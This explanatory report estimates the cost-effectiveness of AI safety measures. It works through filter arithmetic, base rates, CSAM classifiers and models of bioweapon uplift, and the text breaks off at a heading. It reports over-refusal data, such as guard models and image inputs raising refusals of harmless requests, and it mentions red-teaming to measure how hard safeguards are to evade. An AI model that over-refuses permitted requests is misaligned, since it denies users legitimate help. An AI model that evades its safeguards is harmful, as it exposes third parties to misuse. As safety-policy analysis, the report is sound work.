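# Estimating the cost-effectiveness of AI safety measures: content filters, red-teaming and evaluations

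## The calculation and its terms

Estimating the cost-effectiveness of an AI safety measure means comparing the harm it prevents with the money and computing power it uses and the useful answers it blocks. Developers of AI assistants make this comparison when deciding what to build into a product, regulators before making a measure a legal duty, and funders before paying for safety work. This report covers content filters, red-teaming and evaluations. A content filter, or classifier, is a model that scores requests or answers for harmfulness and blocks or escalates those above a threshold. Red-teaming means paying or asking people to try to defeat a system's safeguards. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, often before its release.

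Governments have long compared the costs and benefits of roads and railways. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, has officials compare the costs, benefits and risks of each option with "business as usual", meaning whatever would happen if nobody acted. An AI company can use the same framework to decide whether to add a content filter to its assistant. The filter would stop some harmful use, but it would also use computing power on every request and block some harmless requests. The company has to judge whether the harm avoided outweighs these costs.

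### Four possible outcomes

The unit of traffic is the exchange: one user request together with the model's answer. An exchange is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either flags it or lets it pass, which makes four outcomes. An invented example will carry the arithmetic from here on. The assistant handles 1 billion exchanges a month, and one in a million is harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. Rounded, a month then looks like this:

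| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 500,000 | 999,499,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Total | 500,900 | 999,499,100 | 1,000,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of exchanges that are harmful before any safeguard acts, here 1,000 in a billion. Some analysts count harmful users instead of harmful exchanges, which gives a different number for the same service. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags, here 0.05%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 900 of 500,900, or less than 0.2%. This low figure is due more to the low base rate than to the quality of the filter.

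Lowering a content filter's threshold tends to raise both recall and the false positive rate, because the filter catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones. A recall figure therefore means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

### The formula and a worked example

The four outcomes turn into money as follows:

Net benefit = N·π·r·h − N·c − N·(1−π)·f·w − F

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
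|---|---|---|
| N | exchanges per month | 1 billion |
| π | base rate | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| r | recall | 90% |
| h | average damage per harmful exchange | $1,000 |
| c | added compute per exchange | $0.0001 |
| f | false positive rate | 0.05% |
| w | cost of one false refusal | $0.10 |
| F | fixed costs per month | $0 |

A false refusal is a harmless exchange that the system blocks. In the example, the filter blocks everything it flags, so every false positive is a false refusal. The value of c is based on the assistant's running cost, which is $0.01 of compute per exchange. The filter adds 1% to that.

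Of the 1 billion exchanges in a month, N·π = 1,000 are harmful. The filter stops 900 of them, which avoids $900,000 of harm at $1,000 each. Running the filter on all 1 billion exchanges costs $100,000, at a hundredth of a cent each. The filter also refuses about 500,000 harmless requests, which adds $50,000 at ten cents each. The total cost is $150,000, so the net benefit is $750,000 a month.

F is zero only to keep the example simple. A real filter needs engineers to maintain it and usually people to review what it flags, and their salaries hardly change with traffic. The UK government tells its officials to leave out sunk costs, which are money already spent that no decision can recover. By the same rule, a developer deciding whether to use a filter should include the cost of building it in F only if it hasn't been built yet.

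The $1,000 assigned to each harmful exchange is an average, based on a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion loss. With 1,000 harmful exchanges a month and no filter, the chance of that loss in any given month is about one in a thousand. The filter cuts it to about one in ten thousand, so the developer would probably pay $150,000 a month for decades without the filter preventing a single disaster. Averaging also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million. Many people would pay more than $1 million to eliminate such a risk, and for them the formula understates the benefit.

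Apart from compute and fixed costs, the case for the filter depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a false refusal. The example assumes a factor of 10,000 ($1,000 against $0.10). At its base rate and error rates, a factor of about 556 would be enough to offset the false refusals. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) raises the same question for models that accept images as well as text. Attaching an image made three such models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Refusals of harmless borderline requests rose by 51, 34 and 23 percentage points, while the harm prevented came to 18, 5 and 6 points. If one request in ten is harmful, a harmful answer must be roughly 25 to 60 times as bad as a false refusal for the change to be worthwhile. If one in a thousand is harmful, the factor is roughly 2,800 to 6,800. People can therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same measurements,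 depending on whether they think a harmful answer is that much worse.

### Compared with what

Each term in the formula should measure a difference from what would have happened without the filter. The benefit term should therefore be the incremental benefit, which counts only the flagged harmful exchanges that would otherwise have gone through, rather than the total benefit, which counts every harmful exchange the filter flags.

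The gap between the two can be large because most assistants already refuse many harmful requests through their training. Suppose the model in the example would refuse 500 of its 1,000 harmful requests without the filter. If the filter still catches 90% of each half, 450 of its 900 catches are requests the model would have refused anyway. The harm avoided drops to $450,000 and the net benefit to $300,000.

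Even with this correction, the estimate probably overstates the filter's benefit. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that recall was lower on harmful requests that a model answers than on those it refuses. A published recall figure that combines the two therefore overstates what a filter adds. The example avoids this problem by assuming that the model would have answered in all 1,000 harmful exchanges, so the filter's total and incremental benefits are equal.

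The term f should likewise count only the false refusals that a safeguard adds. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether a filter or the model itself refused it. This is reasonable, since the user cannot tell the difference and does not care. On the paper's set of 100 harmless test prompts, the unprotected model refused 8%. Adding a guard model (a separate model that screens prompts) raised the figure to 26%, so 18 percentage points belong in f. Both figures come from test prompts, so they are weak evidence about the rate in ordinary traffic, which the 0.05% in the example represents.

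### Money on one side or on both

The calculation so far is a cost-benefit analysis because it values both harm and cost in dollars and produces a net sum. A cost-effectiveness analysis values only the costs in money and measures the benefit in its own unit, such as the number of harmful exchanges stopped. The UK government recommends cost-benefit analysis for detailed comparisons. It reserves cost-effectiveness analysis for cases where the main benefits are hard to price or where the options deliver the same output by different means. It gives national security as an example of an impact that is generally hard to price, and much of what people fear from AI misuse concerns national security.

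In the example the filter spends $150,000 to stop 900 harmful exchanges. That is $167 for each one, or six stopped per $1,000. Nobody had to put a value on h to get there, and the figure is enough to rank the filter above a measure that stops the same sort of exchange for $300. It cannot tell the developer whether to buy either. For that, someone has to say whether stopping a harmful exchange is worth more than $167. This is the break-even value of h, the value at which the measure's benefit equals its cost. (British officials call it a switching value.)

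Ratios also mislead when the options differ in size. The filter avoids $6 of harm per dollar, while a crude list of forbidden words that stopped 100 harmful exchanges for $1,000 would avoid $100 per dollar. But the list's net benefit would be $99,000, compared with $750,000 for the filter, so a developer who can have only one should choose the filter.

### Who bears each item

The formula adds together costs borne by different people. The developer pays for the compute and the fixed costs. The blocked user bears most of w, the nuisance of rephrasing a request or going elsewhere, though the developer bears some of it if the user cancels a subscription. The harm, h, falls mostly on third parties who never used the assistant, such as the target of a fraud or people near a released pathogen.

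A regulator counts all of this. A company that considers only its own finances counts the $100,000 of compute and whatever part of the $900,000 would come back to it through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. If it expects to bear less than a ninth of the harm, it loses money on the filter, even though society gains $750,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by a large international group of experts, describes this as a typical market failure, because harms fall on outsiders and companies may have too little reason to invest in preventing them. It adds that it remains unclear how much of the cost existing liability law would return to the developer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes reputational risk as often a key motive for adopting safeguards where regulation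 is unsettled. That motive is strongest for harms that the public can trace to a particular product.

Anyone who publishes an estimate should say whose costs and benefits it includes, because payments between parties can otherwise be counted twice. If a court makes the developer compensate a victim, the payment is a cost to the developer and a gain to the victim, so the two cancel out for society, but the original injury is still a cost.

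### Filters and evaluations

A content filter prevents harm directly by blocking exchanges that would have led to it. Evaluations and red-teaming reduce harm only if somebody acts on the findings. For example, a test may show that a model can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen, but the risk falls only if somebody responds, such as by adding a filter, restricting access or delaying the release. Similarly, a weakness found by red-teaming stays open until the developer fixes it.

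An evaluation that costs $50,000 has a net value of minus $50,000 if the developer in the example would install the filter whatever the result. If a bad result would persuade a reluctant developer to install it, a share of the $750,000 a month can be credited to the evaluation. The size of that share depends on how likely a bad result was (the value of information).

Evaluations sometimes change decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe existing evaluations of safeguards as a patchwork of evidence that is often hard to connect to real decisions. They propose using a red-teaming exercise to estimate how much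 effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then feeding that estimate into a model of how much the assistant raises a person's chance of causing harm. This gives decision-makers an estimate of the added risk that they can act on.

### How much of this anyone can measure

A developer can measure N and c on its own servers and can estimate f by running the filter on ordinary traffic. The benefit-side inputs are much harder to obtain. Bengio and colleagues list several gaps in the evidence, including how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks and how far safeguards reduce them in real-world conditions. These are, in effect, h, π and r. They rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that filters need extra compute and that some attacks get past them. They also name the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real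 uses of AI as a key challenge for policymakers, and note that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

The causes of the shortage will not go away quickly. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update published three months earlier, attributes the shortage partly to how fast new models arrive, which makes it hard for researchers to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. Attackers also change their methods, so a recall of 90% measured on last year's model and attacks may be a poor guide to the next release.

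One response is to run the calculation backwards. In an October 2025 report, RAND, the American research institute, examined what must be true for the benefits of different approaches to AI risk to justify their costs. In the example, the filter would need to catch only 15% of harmful exchanges to cover its $150,000 cost, provided that the base rate and the $1,000 are anywhere near right.

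## How common harmful use is

The worked example assumes that one exchange in a million is harmful. A real developer has to estimate its own base rate, and any error in that estimate directly affects the result. If harmful exchanges are ten times rarer, the same filter avoids a tenth of the harm at almost the same cost. The base rate is hard to estimate, mainly because automatic detection tools raise far more false alarms than there are harmful exchanges.

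### Per exchange, per user, per week

Suppose the 1 billion monthly exchanges in the example come from 20 million users with 50 exchanges each. If 100 of those users send ten harmful requests each, one exchange in a million is harmful and one user in 200,000 is responsible. If 1,000 users send one harmful request each, the rate per exchange is the same, but the rate per user rises to one in 20,000. A developer needs the rate per exchange to decide whether to block single answers and the rate per user to decide whether to close accounts.

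Few developers publish either. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
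| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The shares of users are three to seven times the shares of messages, because one such message is enough to count a user for the week, while all the other messages users send lower the share of messages. For psychosis or mania, the figures imply that if the average user sent 70 messages a week, an affected user would send about ten that show such signs. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs of planning or intent for users but included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts for messages.

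The share of users also depends on the time window. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If they were different people each week and the user base stayed the same, it would approach 8%. OpenAI gives no figure for the overlap between weeks, so an outsider cannot calculate the yearly share from the weekly one. Absolute numbers give a different impression from rates. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people, and 0.07% is 560,000, which describes the same finding as the rate of one message in 10,000.

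These people are in distress, and most are not misusing the model. An exchange with them counts as harmful in the formula only if the model answers badly, so the base rate is the share of such messages multiplied by the share of them that get bad answers. OpenAI estimates that an update to its model led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its guidelines, but it does not say how many remain in ordinary traffic. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's answers complied with the guidelines. Multiplying the other 9% by the 0.05% of messages would not give the base rate, because OpenAI chose those conversations to provoke bad answers and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

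### Counts without a denominator

Companies mostly publish counts of deliberate misuse rather than rates. Between April 15, 2024 and March 31, 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected 859 images of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such material. Calculating a base rate would also require the number of images that users uploaded in that period. Even then the rate would be too low, because Anthropic found the images by hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators already know and so misses new ones. The count also covers only Anthropic's own services, since its partners run their own screening.

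The number of reports can also exceed the number of users or pieces of content reported. OpenAI notes that it may send NCMEC several reports about one user or one piece of content, and that its total includes supplementary reports on especially serious cases. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that a small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of others report little or nothing. ROOST, which makes free moderation software, expects that better tools could increase the number of reports even if the amount of abuse stays the same. A rising count may therefore reflect a developer's improved detection rather than a rising base rate.

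The frequency of other kinds of misuse is no better documented. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-generated scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, but little systematic data on how common they are.

### What a flag means at different base rates

The base rate also determines what a developer can do with a flag. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged exchange is harmful:

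Precision = π·r / (π·r + (1−π)·f)

In the example, 0.18% of flagged exchanges are harmful. This is easier to calculate with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 90% / 0.05% = 1,800. Odds of one to a million therefore become 1,800 to a million. The flag is strong evidence of harm, but the flagged exchange is still almost certainly harmless.

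With the same filter and the same traffic, only the base rate changes here:

| Base rate | True flags per month | False flags per month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 900 | 500,000 | 0.18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | 500,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 500,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900,000 | 499,500 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000,000 | 495,000 | 95% |

Precision passes 50% only when more than about one exchange in 1,800 is harmful. OpenAI makes the same point with a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

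Automatic blocking can be worthwhile with very low precision, because each false refusal costs little. Even if only one request in a million is harmful, false refusals cost about $56 for every $1,000 of harm avoided.

Human review works much less well when harmful use is rare. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute per flag and works 150 hours a month. At a rate of one in a million, the developer needs 56 reviewers, and each meets a real case about once in nine hours of reading, which makes it hard to stay alert. At one in 10,000, the developer needs 66 reviewers, and each meets a real case every six or seven minutes. The wage bill rises by less than a fifth, while the number of real cases rises a hundredfold.

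Low precision does the most damage when flags lead to account bans. Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests come from 100 users who send ten each. If the developer banned users after a single flag, it would remove those 100 along with about 494,000 harmless users, or 2.5% of its customers, every month. Requiring two flags in a month would cut the number of harmless users banned to about 6,000. Requiring three would cut it to about 48 and still remove nearly all of the 100 harmful users.

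That calculation assumes that false flags are random across users, but a crime novelist or toxicologist who trips the filter once will probably trip it again. A three-flag rule would therefore ban more than 48 harmless users, possibly many more. A developer can limit the damage by making the first penalty mild. In ChatGPT, a flagged attempt to obtain or create child abuse material first leads to a warning and a 24-hour pause, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account and a report to the police. A user flagged by mistake therefore loses a day's access before risking a closed account.

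### OpenAI's image classifier

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for an image classifier that detects CSAM. A model card describes how a developer built a model, how well it performs and where it falls short. The classifier estimates whether an image shows abuse even if the image is new, so it can find material that hash matching misses. ROOST, which built the classifier into its software for the launch, calls this the first model card for a CSAM classifier.

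ROOST reports that OpenAI explains in the card why precision on a held-out test set (examples kept back from training) can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. A difference in base rate alone can produce an enormous gap. Testers usually include many harmful items in a test set because they need them to measure recall. If half the items were harmful, the filter in the worked example would have a precision of 99.9% on the test set but 0.18% in live use, with the same recall and false positive rate.

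To measure live performance, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the new classifier produced an estimated 48% fewer flags for roughly the same number of abusive images, and that each flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because a classifier that finds the same images with 52% of the flags has 1/0.52, or about 1.9 times, the precision. The comparison doesn't give the precision itself, which could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. Reviewers have about half as many flagged images to check, so they spend less time on work that can harm their mental health.

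Two early users of the classifier reported more direct figures. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but this is only a loose guide to precision because it also depends on the company's rules for banning. The fal figure does measure precision, but only for fal's users and for flags above a high threshold. On a service where abusive images were 100 times rarer, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of about 2.5%, assuming its error rates stayed the same.

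### Labelling a random sample

The most direct way to estimate a base rate is to draw exchanges at random, have people label them and count the harmful ones. This works well when the harm is fairly common, but rare harms require large samples. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI reports, a reviewer would have to read 20,000 messages to find about ten.

If one exchange in a million is harmful, finding ten harmful ones takes about 10 million labels. At a minute each, that is more than 90 years of full-time work, and it means reading 10 million private exchanges. Even then, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the estimate. Smaller samples usually contain no harmful exchanges. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n exchanges contains none, the base rate is probably below 3/n. A sample of 10,000 with no harmful exchanges therefore shows only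 that the rate is probably below about three in 10,000, which in the example would allow up to 300,000 harmful exchanges a month.

Labellers also make mistakes, and when harmful use is rare, false positives can outnumber real cases. If labellers wrongly mark one harmless exchange in 100,000 as harmful, a sample of 10 million with ten real cases will also yield about 100 false ones. Having a second expert check every positive label helps if the experts agree with each other. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether a model's answers to distressed users were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Deciding whether someone has asked for working malware is probably easier, but a request about a pathogen from someone who may be a biology student could be just as contentious.

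### Sampling by score

A developer can avoid most of this labour by using the filter's scores to choose which exchanges to label. The developer divides the traffic into bands by score, labels a larger share of the more suspicious bands, and weights each harmful exchange found by the number of exchanges it represents. If reviewers label one exchange in eight from a band, each harmful exchange they find there counts as eight.

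In the example, reviewers could label 10,000 of the 500,900 flagged exchanges. They would expect to find 18 harmful ones, which scales up to the correct total of about 900. The 100 harmful exchanges that the filter missed are harder to find because they are among nearly a billion others. Suppose 80 of them scored just below the threshold, in a band of 5 million exchanges. If reviewers labelled one in eight exchanges from that band, or 625,000, they would expect to find about ten harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 80. The developer would then have accounted for 980 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges with 635,000 labels instead of 10 million.

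The last 20 are scattered among about 994 million exchanges that the filter scored as harmless. If reviewers label 100,000 of those, they will almost certainly find nothing and put the number at zero. If they do find one, it will count as almost 10,000, and the overall estimate will be ten times too high. The method therefore saves labelling work only where the filter ranks harmful exchanges near the top. It tends to miss those that the filter was never trained to recognise, such as requests in coded language or in a language with little training data. A small random sample from the lowest band is still worth labelling, because no other part of the design can reveal a large number of harmful exchanges that the filter misses.

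### Correcting the flag rate

The cheapest method needs no new labels, provided that the developer already knows the filter's error rates. The share of all exchanges that the filter flags is made up of true and false flags:

Flag rate = π·r + (1−π)·f

Solving for the base rate gives:

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works well when the condition is common. If 1% of exchanges were harmful, the filter in the example would flag 0.95% of all traffic. A developer who thought the false positive rate was 0.04% when it was really 0.05% would estimate a base rate of 1.01%, close to the true 1%.

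For rare harms the correction breaks down. Take a flag rate of 0.05% and a recall of 90%:

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.05% | zero |
| 0.06% | negative |

A change of one hundredth of a percentage point moves the estimate from no misuse to more than 100,000 harmful exchanges a month. The true flag rate in the example is 0.05009%, and only the last digit reflects misuse. To estimate the base rate with a standard error of half its value, the developer would have to measure f on about 2.5 billion exchanges, or two and a half months of the assistant's entire traffic, after someone had confirmed that all of them were harmless.

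The false positive rate also changes over time. If the assistant becomes popular with chemistry students, or a new crime series prompts people to ask about poisons, the filter will flag more harmless exchanges, and the formula's estimate of misuse will jump even if actual misuse hasn't changed.

OpenAI's figures on distress fall between these extremes. With a filter as accurate as the one in the example, an error of 0.01 percentage points in f would shift an estimate of 0.05% of messages by about a fifth, and an estimate of 0.01% by more than its whole value. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. It does not publish the error rates of its detection system, so outsiders cannot check how much of the 0.01% for psychosis or mania might be false positives.

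Errors in recall do less damage because they change the estimate roughly in proportion, but they can still be large. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal of OpenAI's image classifier caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A developer that assumed 90% recall throughout would underestimate abuse of Black children by about a third, so the children the classifier protects least would appear to need less protection than they do.

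Karne found that monitors catch a smaller share of the harmful requests that a model answers, so a correction that uses one overall recall figure would probably also undercount those requests.

### What moves the base rate

A good estimate can go out of date within weeks, often because the developer has launched something new. A text-only assistant has no base rate for generated abuse images, but ROOST expects any service that lets people upload, generate or edit images or video to face CSAM sooner or later. Suppose the assistant in the example adds an image generator that handles 50 million exchanges a month, of which one in 50,000 is harmful. Harmful exchanges double to 2,000 a month, but the overall base rate only rises from 1 to 1.9 in a million because most exchanges are still text. With the same error rates, a flag on an image exchange would have a precision of 3.5%, about 20 times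 that of a flag on text. The developer should therefore estimate the base rate for each feature separately, and may want a different threshold for each.

The mix of users matters just as much. A version sold to schools and one that anyone can use without an account may have very different base rates, even if they run on the same model. A new group of customers can also change the false positive rate. If a pharmaceutical company gives the assistant to all its chemists, they will ask more harmless questions about toxic compounds, and the filter will flag some of them.

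The filter also changes the base rate. Once people know about it, the developer can no longer observe how many harmful requests there would be without it. Suppose half of the misusers in the example give up after the filter goes live. The logs then contain 500 harmful requests a month, of which the filter blocks 450, and the developer credits it with $450,000 of avoided harm. That figure leaves out deterrence, since harmful answers from this assistant have fallen by 950, from 1,000 to 50. But counting all 950 would overstate the harm prevented, because some of the people who gave up will have gone to another system (displacement).

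Blocked users can also raise the count by trying again. One person who rephrases a refused request nine times produces ten harmful exchanges instead of one, which raises the rate per exchange tenfold but not the rate per user. A 24-hour pause like ChatGPT's cuts the retries short, so it can lower the rate per exchange without permanently deterring anyone.

A developer can avoid these distortions by first running the filter for a few weeks so that it scores exchanges but blocks none. Users then have nothing to react to, and reviewers can sample by score from traffic that the filter has not yet changed. This may be acceptable for spam or petty fraud, but not for child abuse images or instructions for a pathogen, where the developer would be knowingly letting harmful answers through to improve a statistic. For those harms, the developer has to infer the original base rate from the attempts that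 people still make once the filter is blocking.

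## How much harm a safeguard could prevent

Estimating damage takes more than a count of harmful exchanges, because most people who ask an assistant for something dangerous probably never act on the answer, and some of those who do would have succeeded without it. The worked example combines these factors into one figure, $1,000 of damage per harmful exchange. To defend such a figure, a developer needs to break it into parts that someone can estimate.

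### From an exchange to expected damage

The damage an assistant adds depends on how many people attempt something harmful, how much the assistant improves their chances, and what a success costs:

Added damage = A·(p₁ − p₀)·D

Here A is the number of attempts, p₀ the chance that an attempt succeeds without the assistant, p₁ the chance that it succeeds with the assistant, and D the damage from one success. The uplift is p₁ − p₀.

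The $1,000 could arise as follows, using invented values. Suppose the 1,000 harmful exchanges a month come from 100 users with ten each. One such user in 1,000 seriously attempts something that would cause $1 billion in damage, and the assistant raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%. The assistant's help then adds 1/1,000 × 1% × $1 billion = $10,000 of expected damage per user, or $1,000 per exchange.

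Leaving out p₀ would double that figure. An attempt with the assistant's help succeeds 2% of the time, which implies $2,000 of damage per exchange, but no filter can prevent the half that would have happened anyway with a search engine and a textbook. The mistake is easy to make because accounts of misuse usually describe what an offender did with an AI system and rarely what the same person would have done without one.

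The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, but more people may try if the assistant makes success look more likely. Suppose two users in 1,000 make an attempt instead of one, each with a 2% chance of success. The added damage is then $3,000 per exchange, three times the original figure, although the uplift per attempt hasn't changed.

### A model of one attacker and one epidemic

The most detailed public attempt to estimate these quantities concerns biological weapons. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, examines how much more often an individual or very small group would cause an epidemic if AI could coach them. It multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the education and money to try, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also carry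 out an attack, the share who would want to, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that follow.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. An arrow marks a value that changes once AI systems can coach people in both laboratory work and the planning of an attack:

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degrees in science or engineering | Others |
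|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, could carry out an attack | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's tables label the third row as the share whom somebody would catch or stop, but the totals for the PhDs and the others fit much better if it is the share who get through.)

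The first three rows give the number of people who could engineer a virus, which rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The fourth row converts that number into attacks per year. Righetti then assumes that each attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, and that such an epidemic kills 2.5 million on average. The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

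The number of capable people increases elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups whose members rarely want to do such a thing. The PhDs are the most likely to try, but a coach could teach them much less.

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $8.75 million each, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. The total is $105 billion a year, which the report rounds to $100 billion. The $8.75 million is a value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $87.50 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. Righetti applies this American figure to deaths anywhere in the world and leaves out illness, lost schooling and economic damage.

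Multiplying the central values does not give the published totals. For example, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750 deaths, but Righetti reports 2,000. The totals are the middle results from simulations that draw each input from a range. Those ranges extend much further upwards than downwards, so the average result is higher than the middle one. A cost-benefit calculation should use the average, so the $100 billion may be too low even if every input is right.

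The evidence for the inputs is very uneven. Statistics on degrees and wealth support the number of people, and records of natural pandemics support the death toll, but the 20% chance of an epidemic rests heavily on private conversations with experts. To estimate the share of people who would try, Righetti looked at comparable crimes and chose a rate similar to that of known attempts by Americans to assassinate a US president, about 32 per 400 million person-years. A better comparison is hard to think of, but the final estimate is directly proportional to the rate chosen.

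Righetti's estimate of laboratory success uses persistence, which is not a factor in the multiplication. Of the would-be attackers who put in a month of work, about 32% would keep going for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. To raise the overall success rate by much, AI therefore has to help people who would otherwise give up early. This drop-off is also a reason to value safeguards that only slow attackers down.

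Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) reviewed the model. Their combined median was 2,000 deaths a year in the baseline and 8,000 in the AI scenario, an increase half the size of Righetti's. For the six experts alone, the medians were 5,000 and 7,000. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but the experts' increase of 2,000 deaths equals a loss of about $18 billion a year, less than a fifth of the headline figure. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering, which probably moved their estimates towards his.

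The $100 billion figure covers every AI system able to pass two tests, assuming nobody has added safeguards. The first is a randomised trial in which the AI's help raises the share of science graduates who manage to produce an influenza virus by ten percentage points. In the second, graduates use the AI to write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. A developer therefore can't enter the $100 billion into the formula as the benefit of a filter. One assistant's share depends on how easily its users could get the same help elsewhere.

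In the worked example, 12,000 harmful exchanges a year carry a combined 1.2% chance of a $1 billion loss, which is close to Righetti's annual probability of an epidemic in the AI scenario. Yet the expected harm is $12 million a year, less than one eight-thousandth of $100 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from the damage per event. At $8.75 million per death, a $1 billion loss is equivalent to 114 deaths, while 2.5 million deaths are equivalent to a loss of about $22 trillion.

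### What experts expected

Other researchers have skipped the individual steps and asked people for the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) had reached a given level of ability by early 2026.

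The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% assuming an AI system could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers. Even if every such epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 expected deaths a year, or $10.5 billion at Righetti's value per death.

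The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, and with safeguards it fell to 0.4%. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points is nearly 90% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. The 1.5% estimate is for a different scenario, so subtracting 0.4% from it would overstate the reduction.

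A content filter can't be credited with all of that, because the 0.4% applies only if companies keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect those models against jailbreaks, and major economies require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Screening works on anyone who needs to buy genetic material, whichever AI system gave the advice, so it would keep some of its value even if every filter failed.

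Forecasts of this kind depend a lot on who makes them. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) used an earlier tournament to estimate annual mortality from new biological dangers. The specialists' forecasts implied a risk about 20 times as high as the superforecasters'. This makes the close agreement in the later survey less reassuring.

Most survey participants expected AI to beat the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a top team by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast would put the risk at about 1.5% from then on. Developers should be cautious about using that number, because experts who thought the milestone was years away may have imagined many other advances happening along with it, and AI reached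 it without them.

### What happened in the laboratory

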